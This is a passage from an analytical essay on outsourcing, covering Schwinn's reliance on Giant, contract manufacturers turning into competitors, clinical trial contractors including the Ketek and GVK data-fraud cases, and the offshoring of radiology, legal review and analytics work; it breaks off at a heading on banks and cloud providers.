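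Upham's argument applies to the middle and top of the market. In 2000 specialist shops sold about 31 percent of bicycles in the United States, at an average of around $360, while mass retailers sold 60 percent at an average of $75. Schwinn's later history suggests that a brand without factories can do well selling cheaper bicycles. Pacific Cycle bought Schwinn out of a second bankruptcy in 2001, imported most of its bicycles from seven Chinese factories and sold them through chains such as Wal-Mart. By 2004 it had only about 350 American employees and sold more than a quarter of all bicycles bought in the United States. Most independent dealers had stopped supporting Schwinn, but Pacific Cycle no longer depended on them.

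Upham doesn't say how many dealers dropped Schwinn in the 1980s or why. Schwinn had also angered independent dealers in some cities by opening its own shops there, and they would have been angry no matter who made the bicycles.

### How much of the decline was due to outsourcing

Schwinn was in trouble before it hired Giant. According to The Seattle Times, it kept making heavy, durable bicycles while Mongoose took the market for BMX bikes and newcomers such as Trek and Specialized sold mountain bikes. Schwinn had neglected its Chicago factory, which couldn't make enough of the lightweight bicycles customers wanted.

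Upham treats the failure of a later Schwinn factory, in Greenville, Mississippi, as evidence that the company had lost the ability to make good bicycles. But according to The Seattle Times, the factory opened in 1981, so years of outsourcing to Giant can't explain its early problems. Schwinn probably made those problems worse by sending its best engineers to Taiwan that same year. A later attempt to make bicycles in Hungary, which also fell short of the quality Schwinn needed, fits Upham's argument better.

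Schwinn's competitors fit the argument less well. Upham reports that in the late 1980s Giant was also making practically all the bicycles for Trek, Specialized and Fisher. These companies were taking customers from Schwinn while using the same supplier. They understood what mountain bikers wanted, whereas Schwinn's marketing staff had at first dismissed the sport as a fad. Outsourcing probably made it harder for Schwinn to catch up, but it wasn't why Schwinn had fallen behind.

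Upham may overstate how much Trek outsourced. In 2004 Trek still made every bicycle priced above $800, about 30 percent of its production, in the United States. Its brand manager, Zapata Espinoza, admitted that a complete bicycle from abroad cost about as much as welding one at home, but said that making its own bicycles let Trek control the process.

### What Giant owed to Schwinn

Shih-Fen Chen, a professor of international marketing at Brandeis University, used Schwinn as an example of "suicidal outsourcing" in a newspaper article. Chen pointed out that Giant introduced the world's first mass-produced carbon-fibre frame only six years after its alliance with Schwinn began. In BikeBiz's *Outsourcing prof got it wrong*, John Kawecki, a director of Giant's British company, replied that Giant had many designers of its own in Europe and America. He said they had developed its Maestro suspension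 in the United States, and that Mike Burrows had designed its compact road frame in Britain. BikeBiz added that an earlier Giant suspension system, which Chen had also mentioned, had nothing to do with Schwinn, because Giant had designed it in Europe with help from Renault's Formula One team.

Chen answered that Giant could have grown by itself after learning what Schwinn had taught it. This is a weaker claim, and Kawecki's examples don't refute it, since they concern what Giant designed later. But Giant also learned from Japan. Liu had learned Japanese as a child and had gone there to study the bicycle industry, then the best in the world. Giant also had nine years of experience before Schwinn's engineers arrived. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that this would have helped it learn from them.

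Giant also kept investing in its own expertise. It built a factory in the Netherlands, where labour cost 70 percent more than in Taiwan, to stay close to European racing cyclists. Twice a year it brought its designers from three continents to its Taiwanese factories to work on lighter, stronger frames. Schwinn probably saved Giant several years, and Schwinn's orders paid for much of Giant's factory capacity. Neither would have been enough if Giant had stopped developing bicycles, as many suppliers do when their customers provide the designs.

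### How a supplier becomes a rival

Giant's rise fits a pattern that *When Your Contract Manufacturer Becomes Your Competitor* (Arruñada and Vázquez, 2006) describes in several industries. A contract manufacturer learns to make the product because its customer has to share designs and know-how. It then takes orders from the customer's competitors, which lowers its costs and exposes it to a wider range of products than any one customer makes. As other contract manufacturers reach the same scale, their costs converge, and low costs no longer give any of them an advantage. The obvious way to earn more is to take over work that customers had kept, such as research and marketing.

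By this stage the supplier mainly lacks a brand and a way to reach buyers. Arruñada and Vázquez think that a reputation for good manufacturing gives a new brand immediate credibility, and that the supplier can approach the same distributors its customer uses. A supplier that can't learn enough through its contracts can buy a customer's whole business. The Taiwanese manufacturer BenQ, for example, bought Siemens' mobile phone division in 2005. The deal gave it a well-known brand and decades of management experience, but its German phone subsidiary filed for insolvency the following year.

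Sodhi and Tang (2013), in *Strategies and Tactics of Chinese Contract Manufacturers and Western OEMs (2001-2011)*, give a more successful example. Galanz, a Chinese company that began by making 10,000 microwave ovens a year, made ovens for the Japanese company Toshiba and eventually bought most of Toshiba's microwave business. By 2007 Galanz held about 40 percent of the world market. Sodhi and Tang took their examples from the business press, which is more likely to cover suppliers like Galanz than suppliers whose own brands failed.

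A popular story about Dell and Asus follows the same steps more neatly, but its order of events is doubtful. As the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen told it, Asus began by making simple circuit boards for Dell, then offered to take over the motherboard, the assembly, the supply chain and finally the design. Dell's costs fell each time, and Asus then brought out its own computers. The story explains how a series of sensible decisions can create a competitor. However, Asus was selling motherboards under its own name in the early 1990s, so it didn't wait for Dell to hand over the rest of the computer before building a brand. In 2008 it moved its contract manufacturing into a separate company, Pegatron, which suggests that combining the two businesses had become awkward.

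### Why many suppliers stay suppliers

*When Your Supplier Becomes Your Competitor* (SupplyChainBrain, 2015) notes that Foxconn, Jabil, Flextronics and Celestica all became very large while remaining mainly contract manufacturers. In Kosdrosky's *When a supplier becomes a competitor* (2015), Brian Wu, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan, compares launching a brand to any other entrepreneurial venture and says that most suppliers who try it will fail. This is his judgment, and he gives no count of attempts. He adds that a buyer might be able to pay a supplier enough not to take the risk.

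Wu and Zhixi Wan modeled the buyer's choices mathematically in *When Suppliers Climb the Value Chain* (2015). A simpler calculation shows the basic trade-off. Suppose launching a brand costs a supplier $30 million and has a 20 percent chance of earning it $300 million. The expected gain is $60 million minus $30 million, or $30 million. The supplier should launch the brand even if it would lose a contract worth $20 million in future profits. If the buyer raises the contract's value to $35 million, the supplier does better by keeping the contract.

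Whether the buyer should pay the extra $15 million depends on how much it would lose to a successful rival. If it would lose $200 million, a 20 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $40 million, so it should pay. If it would lose only $50 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so it should take the risk.

A University of Oregon summary of the model calls this option "accommodating". The buyer can also drop the supplier, which Wan and Wu call "dumping", but it then has to find another one or make the product itself, probably at a higher cost. They also suggest a less obvious option, "squeezing", in which the supplier accepts a price close to its costs in return for the chance to learn, while the buyer develops its next product. Wu warned that squeezing gives suppliers a reason to leave, so it makes most sense for a buyer that expects to be selling something better by the time they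 do.

Schwinn didn't pay Giant enough to stay out of the market, moved orders elsewhere before it could manage without Giant, and had no new generation of bicycles ready.

### When entry is likely

A supplier is most likely to enter its customer's market when it makes the complete product and already has the scale to do so cheaply. Serving several customers helps a supplier reach that scale, and AI developers that compete with their own customers share this advantage. Buyers must also be willing to try the new brand. A shop owner could compare a Giant with a Schwinn and see that they were the same bicycle, but Foxconn could not make an iPhone without Apple's software.

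Suppliers are more willing to risk competing with their customers when their profits are thin or insecure. Sodhi and Tang found that Chinese contract manufacturers' wages rose by an average of more than 10 percent a year from 2005, and that the manufacturers could not always pass on higher material prices. New competitors could enter the business easily, so a manufacturer that waited might have lost its contracts anyway.

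Customers can make it harder for suppliers to become competitors, but the remedies have drawbacks. Upham thought Schwinn should have divided its orders among several small firms so that none learned everything, but smaller orders would have meant higher prices. Arruñada and Vázquez warn that a supplier cut off from other customers falls behind on both cost and technology. They prefer that companies keep their newest products in-house. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, continued to make its prototypes and most advanced routers itself. Porsche had a Finnish company assemble the Boxster, its entry-level sports car, but kept building the 911, the model in which it introduced its innovations.

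## Drug companies and contract research organizations

The firms that run clinical trials for drug companies are unlikely to become their competitors, as Giant became Schwinn's, because they get no share of the patent on the drug and have no medicines of their own to sell. The danger instead is that a drug company may not know whether its own evidence is sound.

### What the contractor does

Before a drug company can sell a new medicine, it has to show regulators that the medicine works and is safe, mainly through trials on people. The *sponsor* is the company that starts a trial and is responsible for it. Independent doctors, called *investigators*, enrol patients and treat them according to a written plan, the *protocol*. *Clinical monitors* visit the investigators' workplaces, called *sites*, and check that the forms going to the sponsor match the patients' medical records.

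A *contract research organization* (CRO) is a firm that does clinical trial work for sponsors. Since the mid-1980s, drug companies have hired CROs mainly to monitor trial sites and manage data. A sponsor can hand over most of a trial or only some of the tasks, choosing separately for each trial. The sponsor normally still decides whether to continue developing the drug.

Azoulay (2004), in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, found that the share of trials involving a contract research organization (CRO) tripled from 7.7 percent in 1995 to 22.9 percent in 1999. By 2001 CROs were earning almost $7 billion a year, up to a fifth of what companies spent on clinical development. These figures are too old to estimate today's share.

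### Which trials companies keep

Azoulay studied how companies choose which trials to outsource. He used records of 6,826 trials that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999, and he interviewed people at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven CROs.

He argued that monitors produce data when they check forms against medical records, and knowledge when they work out something about the drug, the disease or the trial that they were not assigned to look for. One biotechnology company was testing a drug for pulmonary hypertension, a life-threatening lung condition, and could not understand why so few patients were joining. Its monitors noticed that private clinics were enrolling far fewer patients than academic hospitals. Patients needed a lung biopsy to qualify, and the clinics had to send their samples away and wait several days for the result. The company replaced the biopsy with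 a specialized X-ray, and enrolment improved.

It is hard to write a contract that pays for this. CROs counted how many forms each monitor checked and how quickly errors were resolved, and they based bonuses and promotions largely on such numbers. A monitor who normally checks 40 forms a day might spend one day finding out why the clinics are slow. She may save the sponsor months, but she will have checked 40 fewer forms. A manager who supervised CROs told Azoulay, "Anything beyond the contract you do not get." Some CROs also promised experienced teams and then sent beginners. Drug companies' own monitors usually stayed with one drug, and their managers judged them on more than the numbers.

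Azoulay therefore expected companies to keep in-house the trials in which knowledge mattered most. He couldn't measure how much knowledge mattered directly, so he used the share of a trial's sites at academic medical centres, where doctors build careers on discoveries. Academic sites made up 65 percent of the average in-house trial and 45 percent of the average outsourced one. After he allowed for other differences, a trial with the average academic share of about 61 percent had a 17.3 percent chance of being outsourced, compared with 14 percent for a trial with only academic sites. The pattern held even among trials of the same drug. Companies also outsourced fewer than 10 percent of early cancer trials, which usually test a drug on people for the first time.

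The effect is modest, and the measure is indirect. Companies also choose prominent academics to impress regulators and doctors. Azoulay checked whether the pattern was weaker in trials where prestige probably mattered more. He thought the result supported his interpretation, but the differences were too uncertain to settle the question. His data also leave out trials in which the CRO recruited the doctors itself.

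If Azoulay is right, companies were keeping the work they learned most from. A monitor who follows a drug from one trial to the next remembers what went wrong last time. Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm could not easily buy back that kind of experience. But Azoulay studied where companies sent their trials, not whether companies that outsourced the difficult ones lost expertise.

### Speed and cost

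CROs can save money by sharing staff among clients. Suppose three drug companies each need 100 monitors in a busy year and 40 in a quiet one. If only one is busy at a time, a CRO can serve all three with 180 monitors, while separate departments staffed for busy years would need 300. Managers often gave this reason for outsourcing. Azoulay found that companies outsourced more when their workload jumped unexpectedly, but the effect disappeared once he compared trials within the same company.

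CROs also had good reason to hurry, since contracts often penalized late data. In Azoulay's sample, the protocols set an average length of 21 weeks for outsourced trials and 32 weeks for in-house trials. Companies therefore tended to outsource shorter trials, but these planned lengths don't show whether CROs finished trials sooner. Azoulay did not compare the costs or actual durations of similar trials, so his study makes savings plausible but does not measure them.

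Speed can also be the wrong goal. As Azoulay pointed out, a slow trial that wins approval for a drug is worth much more than a fast one that ends in rejection.

### The Ketek trial

In 2001 the drug company Aventis began study 3014, which compared its new antibiotic, Ketek, with an established one in patients with respiratory infections. The plan was to enrol 24,000 patients at 2,000 or more sites under conditions close to ordinary medical practice. Azoulay's account suggests that a company would outsource such a large, data-heavy trial, and Aventis hired a CRO, PPD, to monitor it. In its *Warning Letter* (2007), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, reconstructed what happened at one site.

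Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor working alone in rural Alabama, had never run an FDA-regulated trial. She enrolled 407 patients in about three months. The protocol recommended no more than 50 per site, but in December 2001 Aventis allowed up to 500, without increasing its monitoring enough to match.

PPD's monitors first visited in late November, when she had enrolled 65 patients. They noticed that her study coordinator was filling in the dates on consent forms for some patients and for the doctor. In January an Aventis auditor found more problems with the consent forms and said that the site's staff didn't know which side effects they had to report. Kirkman Campbell then enrolled another 80 patients.

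When PPD returned in February, enrolment had ended. The monitors found laboratory results so alike that they might have come from a single sample. On many days she had enrolled ten or more patients, seconds or a minute apart, often when the office was closed for lunch. One patient's signature on a consent form looked like the coordinator's handwriting. In March PPD noted that the site had reported no side effects for the first 360 patients.

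PPD told Aventis about its concerns in February, and the two companies discussed them on 4 March. An Aventis statistician was supposed to calculate how likely the matching laboratory results were to occur by chance. He couldn't decide what counted as "similar", so he compared Kirkman Campbell's site with the two others that had enrolled the most patients. One of them showed the same pattern, and he concluded that a systematic problem at Kirkman Campbell's site was unlikely. PPD's own analysis had suggested the other possibility, that both sites had the problem, but the FDA found no evidence that Aventis looked into it.

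The monitoring plan required checks on a quarter of the patients' records. By the March meeting, PPD and Aventis had checked 12 percent. PPD's next visit was in April, after every patient had finished, and it produced at least 89 memos recording violations that it was too late to correct. In July, PPD stopped trying to get answers from the doctor, and Aventis submitted the trial's results to the FDA.

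FDA inspectors went to the site in October 2002. Kirkman Campbell later pleaded guilty to mail fraud over a patient who did not exist, and a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison. According to an FDA notice, the court also ordered her to pay Aventis more than $925,000. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had helped monitor the site for PPD, disputed that Aventis was a victim. She told Congress that Aventis and PPD had both known about the problems and done nothing, as reported in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007).

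The FDA concluded that Aventis had failed to make its investigators follow the rules, monitor the trial properly or choose qualified doctors. One of the doctors who enrolled the most patients had been on probation for gross negligence when Aventis selected him. The FDA inspected eight sites to check the data and found that four had produced unreliable results. Aventis remained accountable after hiring PPD, because the FDA held that Aventis "retains responsibility for ensuring proper monitoring".

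The FDA was slow too. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes an internal FDA memo that found nobody could be confident in the data from any of the trial's sites. The memo was dated March 2004, more than three years before the warning letter.

Aventis learned about the problems even though it had outsourced the monitoring, because PPD's monitors saw the warning signs and reported them. Aventis also had its own auditors and a statistician. The monitors could not act themselves, since FDA rules made the sponsor responsible for making a doctor comply or removing her. Aventis could have dropped all 407 patients and lost less than 2 percent of its planned total, although that might have raised awkward questions about other large sites. An in-house monitoring team might have got a decision sooner, but the January visit by Aventis's own auditor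 gives little reason to expect that.

### One laboratory, hundreds of medicines

A CRO with many clients can damage many trials. To sell a generic copy of a medicine, a company usually has to show *bioequivalence*, meaning that the copy releases the same amount of active substance in the body as the original. Bioequivalence studies are fairly routine, and many companies use the same specialist laboratories to run them.

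One of these was GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India. French inspectors found that its staff had manipulated electrocardiograms over at least five years. According to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*, the company had submitted one person's results for several people. The European Medicines Agency decided it could no longer trust the site's work in general. In 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines, according to the agency's *GVK Biosciences*. About 300 others stayed on the market because their makers had enough data from elsewhere.

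GVK replied that the ECGs did not affect the studies' outcomes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (2015). That may be true, since a bioequivalence study depends mainly on measuring the drug in the blood, and the EMA found no evidence that any of the medicines were harmful or ineffective. But staff had faked ECGs for years, so regulators had little reason to trust the other measurements.

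It happened again with Synapse Labs in Pune, which had tested more than 400 medicines for companies in the European Union. Only about 35 had enough supporting data from other sources, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*. The European Commission made the decision to suspend the others binding in May 2024, but countries could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative, according to EMA's *Synapse*.

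Suppose 100 companies each use a different laboratory, and each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of losing regulators' trust in a given year. On average, one company a year loses its data. If all 100 use the same laboratory, the average is still one a year, but all the companies lose their data together, on average once a century. Each company's own risk is the same in both cases, so none has much reason to pay extra for a different laboratory. The difference matters to patients and regulators, because replacing hundreds of medicines at once is much harder than replacing one.

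### The sponsor's responsibility

Drug regulators allow a sponsor to delegate tasks but not responsibility for them, and financial regulators apply the same rule to banks. The main international standard for clinical trials is ICH E6, the good clinical practice guideline written by ICH, a council of regulators and drug companies. ICH adopted the current revision, *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), in January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July, according to EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), and the FDA issued its final version in September, according to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026).

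The revision adds a principle on roles and responsibilities. Sponsors must make clear which activities they have handed over and oversee them properly, according to windpress.info's *Practical applications of the new ICH E6 (R3) guidelines*. The guideline also encourages sponsors to concentrate on the most important risks. In the Ketek trial, that would have meant scrutinizing a first-time investigator with 407 patients much more closely than a typical site.

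Making the sponsor responsible gives it a reason to keep staff who can supervise a CRO, but it doesn't ensure that managers will listen to them. Aventis already had this responsibility in 2002. GVK's clients were also responsible for their own studies, yet the manipulation went on for at least five years.

### Dependence on Chinese contractors

Even a sponsor that supervises its contractors well may be unable to replace them quickly. In a 2024 survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, 79 percent had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturing contractor, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The best-known contractor is WuXi AppTec, which does both research and manufacturing and earned about 65 percent of its 2023 revenue from American customers. Legal 500 attributes WuXi's position partly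 to costs that Western competitors generally can't match. American companies told a government commission that they would need at least eight years to develop alternatives to WuXi. These companies have an interest in asking for a long transition, but moving production does require test runs and regulatory approval of the new factory.

The BIOSECURE Act, which became US law on 18 December 2025, is meant to reduce this dependence. It will bar federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from listed "companies of concern", and from giving contracts or grants for work that uses them. It does not stop drug companies from hiring those firms for other work. As of late November 2026, the prohibitions had not taken effect. The White House budget office had until 18 December to publish its first list, and the prohibitions may not begin until 2028, with exemptions for existing arrangements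 lasting until about 2033.

WuXi AppTec's own status under BIOSECURE is unsettled. In June 2026 the Pentagon put it on a separate list of Chinese military companies, which is one route to a BIOSECURE listing. The company sued, and in August a court blocked the designation. The Pentagon's case had rested partly on a claim that a fund linked to a Chinese state aerospace company held 5.32 percent of WuXi AppTec. The fund owned about 0.001 percent, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. The Pentagon removed the company from its list in November. Barrie (2026) reported in *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list* that the company would face no further national security repercussions, but that was premature, because the budget office can still list it under BIOSECURE by a second route.

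When the Pentagon acted in June, analysts expected drug companies to keep working with Chinese firms because of their lower costs (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist*). Yet the court cited evidence that some customers had cancelled contracts with WuXi AppTec and moved their projects to competitors within weeks. Some work was evidently easier to move than the eight-year estimate suggests. Changing CROs mid-trial is harder because it can delay the drug and disrupt the data.

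## Radiology, legal and analytics work sent abroad

Clinical monitors have to visit the doctors they check, but many other professionals receive and deliver much of their work as computer files. By the mid-2000s, some economists expected a lot of this work to move to countries such as India.

### Blinder's estimate and what happened to the jobs

The best-known estimate came from the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, who calculated in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs, or 28.9 million to 37.8 million of those that existed in 2004, were *potentially offshorable* or would be within a decade or two. He meant that the people doing these jobs could face competition from workers abroad. He did not forecast how many of the jobs would actually move abroad.

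Blinder sorted 817 occupations by asking whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, he treated the job as almost impossible to move, as with taxi drivers and doctors. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues or equipment. Computer programmers didn't, so their jobs were among the easiest to move. Factory workers did, but the whole factory could go abroad, so he put them in between. He then scored the movable jobs, giving higher scores to those that depended less on personal contact. Data entry got 100 and financial analysis 76, while paralegals barely counted as offshorable.

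The scores were Blinder's own judgments, so he hired a personnel specialist to rate the occupations separately. He wrote that the two agreed roughly 80 percent of the time on whether a job could move abroad at all, but his published counts give 587 out of 799, or 73 percent. Two people sorting at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 52 percent of the time. Other economists' estimates of the share of American jobs exposed to offshoring ranged from 11 to 38 percent.

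Twelve years later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. According to a New York Times summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations had grown and 11 had shrunk, with a net loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next tier of occupations had gained more than 1.5 million jobs.

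Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which runs an online marketplace for freelancers and benefits when companies feel comfortable with remote work. Job counts also can't show how fast an occupation would have grown if no work had left. An occupation that adds 20,000 American jobs while another 15,000 go to India looks safe in those counts. Still, Blinder had suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the government projected, and Ozimek found no sign of that.

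Blinder was right that much of this work could be done at a distance. The share of employed Americans working at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations he had rated easiest to offshore. Companies were letting people work away from the office, but often in the same country.

### Reading scans overnight

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, became the standard example of highly trained people who could lose their work to India. An Indian radiologist earned less than $35,000 a year, about an eighth of what an American radiologist earned. Yet *Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) found only about 15 radiologists in India reading American scans. An earlier search by Levy and two colleagues had found only one firm, with three radiologists, according to Health Imaging's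 *Researchers*.

Far more scans went to "nighthawk" services, which read images for hospitals overnight. Suppose a small hospital's emergency room takes a CT scan at three in the morning. The scan goes to a radiologist in Sydney, where it is evening. The radiologist sends back a preliminary report, which the emergency doctor uses to treat the patient. In the morning, a radiologist at the hospital's own practice reads the scan again and signs the final report.

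These services saved money mainly by pooling work. Ignoring nights off, a hospital that pays a radiologist $300,000 a year to read six scans a night spends about $137 per scan. If six such hospitals shared that radiologist, each scan would cost about $23 to read. By 2005 at least 1,000 American hospitals, about a fifth of the total, were buying nighthawk services, and many of the radiologists reading the scans worked in the United States.

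The radiologists reading scans abroad were typically Americans too. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, described radiologists working in a Sydney office tower overlooking the Opera House, and one who had fulfilled his dream of living in Jerusalem. India was harder to staff. Massachusetts General Hospital worked with Wipro, an Indian technology company, on a site where the hospital's own doctors would read Boston scans at night. The radiologist Sanjay Saini recalled in The Seattle Times' *U.S. doctors turn to outsourcing to help diagnose ills* (2004) that the project stopped because the hospital couldn't find American doctors willing to move there.

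### Why the final reading stayed in America

To read American scans legally, a radiologist had to complete an American residency (several years of supervised hospital training), pass the American board examinations, hold a licence in the state where the hospital took the scan, and have the hospital's permission. A radiologist who didn't meet these requirements could not get malpractice insurance, and a doctor who sent them scans risked their own insurance.

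One Indian firm tried to get around this by offering "virtual residents". Trainees in American teaching hospitals often read scans under a senior radiologist's supervision. The firm proposed that fully trained Indian radiologists read scans overnight in the same way, with an American radiologist checking each scan the next morning. It ran a pilot for several months but could not get malpractice insurance, because emergency room doctors received the reports and treated patients before an American-certified radiologist had reviewed them.

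Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was a separate obstacle because by law it does not pay for most services provided abroad. *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007), a notice from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, clarified that this included any part of a service subcontracted abroad. Diagnostic Imaging pointed out that the rule also seemed to stop the largest nighthawk company from doing final readings in Sydney and Zurich. The rule therefore excluded some radiologists because of where they worked, even if they had every American qualification. It still applies to final readings, according to the billing writer Melody Mulaik, while private insurers set their own policies.

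The way insurers paid for scans also weakened the case for hiring cheaper radiologists to read them. Medicare paid 80 to 85 percent of its fee for a CT or MRI scan to the owner of the equipment and the rest to the radiologist. On a $500 scan, the radiologist would earn $75 to $100, so halving the price of the reading would save at most $50. The radiologist Howard Forman noted in *Offshoring, teleradiology, and the future of our specialty* (2006) that radiology groups, not insurers, usually decided whether to send scans out. The groups did so to avoid costly night shifts and had no reason to give away their profitable daytime work.

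David Smith, who runs a radiology practice in Kansas, argued in an online discussion that only Medicare and its sister programme Medicaid prevent large-scale offshoring, and that paying for foreign readings would lead to the specialty's collapse. He may be right that payment rules matter most today, but in 2006 India could not have supplied enough readers. It had about 5,500 radiologists for more than a billion people. At least a third of these radiologists lacked the higher qualification, and the country had only 256 accredited training places a year at that level. The United States had about 27,000 radiologists.

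### Where more of the work could move

The same Indian firm was more successful with *3D reconstruction*, which combines the flat images from a scan into a model of an organ. An American teaching hospital had written detailed protocols for this work so that its technicians' images would look alike. For about seven months, the firm processed copies of the hospital's night and weekend cases for free, and the hospital's staff criticized the results. Once the staff could no longer tell the firm's work from their own, the hospital hired the firm.

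The hospital was happy with the firm but kept its weekday work in-house. The firm charged more than the hospital paid for an ordinary weekday shift, and managers thought new ideas came from technicians, researchers and doctors working together.

Britain and Singapore had public health systems with long waiting lists and more freedom to send readings abroad. In 2004 Britain's National Health Service gave a private company, Alliance Medical, a five-year contract worth £95 million to take and read MRI scans. Alliance sent many of them to radiologists in Belgium, who sometimes used terms in their reports differently than British doctors did. After delays and misunderstandings, the government appointed a professor to oversee an audit, and Alliance moved much of the reading back to English-speaking radiologists.

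Singapore sent X-rays from two public clinics to India and got the results the same day instead of two weeks later. After local radiologists objected, the government asked their professional college to judge whether a foreign provider was suitable, made the Singaporean institutions accountable for quality, and promised random checks.

### Radiologists' jobs and pay

Levy and Yu found no evidence that radiologists had lost jobs to offshoring in any of the three countries. Later pay figures also suggest strong demand. American radiologists earned roughly $275,000 to $300,000 a year in the mid-2000s. In 2025 they averaged $571,000 (about $360,000 in 2006 dollars), the third-highest of any specialty, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. The two figures come from different surveys, and the 2025 one covered only about 177 radiologists, according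 to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. A larger survey of physicians, reported in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, put that year's rise in radiologists' pay at 6.6 percent and ranked radiology seventh among the most recruited specialties.

This rules out the collapse that some people had feared, but nighthawk services may still have slowed the rise in pay. Growing demand for scans and barriers to foreign competition both helped, though pay figures don't show how much each contributed.

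Levy and Yu thought that software able to diagnose simple images would eventually affect the profession more than sending work to Bangalore would. By 2025 radiologists were among the physicians who used AI most, and their pay was still rising.

### Legal work under a responsible lawyer

American law firms also sent work to India, a practice known as *legal process outsourcing*. Document review is a typical example. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search thousands of emails and memos for relevant material and withhold anything legally confidential. Reviewers can also list the renewal dates or liability clauses in contracts.

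In August 2008 the American Bar Association (ABA, 2008) decided that a lawyer may outsource legal work if the lawyer "remains ultimately responsible" for serving the client competently. The ABA's ethics opinions are advisory, because each state makes its own rules. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on the Outsourcing of Legal Services Overseas* found that opinions in other states reached similar conclusions. The hiring lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people doing the work meet professional standards. According to the Oregon State Bar, the ABA suggested checking overseas suppliers' references and investigating the backgrounds of their owners and staff.

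This is close to the arrangement the Indian radiology firm wanted. The person abroad doesn't need an American licence, as long as an American professional supervises the work and answers for it. A lawyer usually has time to check the result before anyone relies on it. If reviewers in India have sorted 100,000 documents, the lawyer can reread 1,000 chosen at random. Finding 20 mistakes would suggest about 2,000 in the whole set. The sample won't show whether one of those mistakes would give the other side a damaging confidential memo, so the lawyer still has to decide which documents need a closer look.

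ABA Journal's *A Qualified Yes* reported that American firms were sending a growing amount of work offshore, especially to India. When the ABA later revised its guidance, its ethics commission acknowledged that the job market for lawyers made some outsourcing controversial, according to the journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*.

Junior lawyers traditionally learned part of their trade by reviewing documents and contracts, so sending this work abroad might have left them with less practice. The evidence is thin and rests mostly on analogy. A British radiologist told Levy and Yu that if the simple spine scans went elsewhere, trainees would see fewer standard cases to learn from and compare with difficult ones. The argument seems as reasonable for contracts, but it isn't evidence that lawyers trained after 2008 were less skilled. The recession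 reduced junior hiring at about the same time, which makes any effect of outsourcing hard to isolate. People now have the same worry about professionals who rely on AI.

### Analytics in company-owned offices

Analytics means using data to answer business questions, such as which borrowers are likely to miss payments. Blinder gave statistical analysis as an example of work that people could do from abroad even though it takes skill and a lot of judgment. The contract is often a bigger problem than distance. A supplier's analysts, like the contract monitors in drug trials, have little reason to pursue what they notice. For example, an analyst preparing a bank's monthly report on missed payments may see that most of the new cases came through one mortgage broker, but the contract pays only for the report.

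A company can avoid that contract by opening its own office abroad, usually called a *captive centre* or *global capability centre*. Its analysts there still cost less than analysts in New York, but they work for the company, so it can ask them to investigate the broker. What they learn about its customers also stays inside the company. Other reasons to prefer a captive centre include keeping control of sensitive data and avoiding the supplier's profit margin.

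Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, and Zinnov, a consultancy that advises on such centres, counted more than 1,700 of them in India in the year to March 2024, with about 1.9 million employees. By 2025 Indian officials were citing about 1,800. These centres also do engineering, computing and accounting, so the totals don't show how much analytics they handle. The totals also don't show how many companies had left a supplier to open a centre.

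Owning the office doesn't guarantee that knowledge reaches the people who need it. If all the analysts who understand a bank's lending model are in Bangalore, managers in New York may be no better able to question it than if a supplier had built it. But they can bring an analyst to New York for a year or promote one to run the lending team, which is much harder with a supplier's employee. Companies can also sell these offices. General Electric opened one in India in 1997 and sold a majority stake in 2004, and the business became Genpact, which does similar work for many companies.

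### What made a task movable

Levy and Yu argued that work moves abroad easily when people can write down the rules for doing it. Rules make it easier to instruct someone far away and to check a sample of the results, as with simple tax returns or scripted customer calls. Blinder thought it mattered more whether the work could be delivered electronically without losing quality.

Nighthawk reading met Blinder's condition but not Levy and Yu's, since nobody could write rules for most diagnoses. Hospitals bought it anyway because they could rely on the reader's American qualifications and have their own radiologist check the scan in the morning. Readers abroad could send final readings over the same connection, but Medicare wouldn't pay for them.

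Clients could therefore send work abroad most easily when they could specify the result, check it before a mistake did harm, and name someone legally responsible for it. The 3D reconstructions had written protocols and a long trial, and document review had a supervising lawyer. The virtual residents were fully trained, but the firm couldn't find anyone to insure their overnight reports.

Software could also take over work that was easy to specify. Typists in India and the Philippines had taken on much of the transcription of American doctors' dictation, and by 2006 speech recognition programs were starting to replace those typists.

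## Banks, cloud providers and the rules on outsourcing

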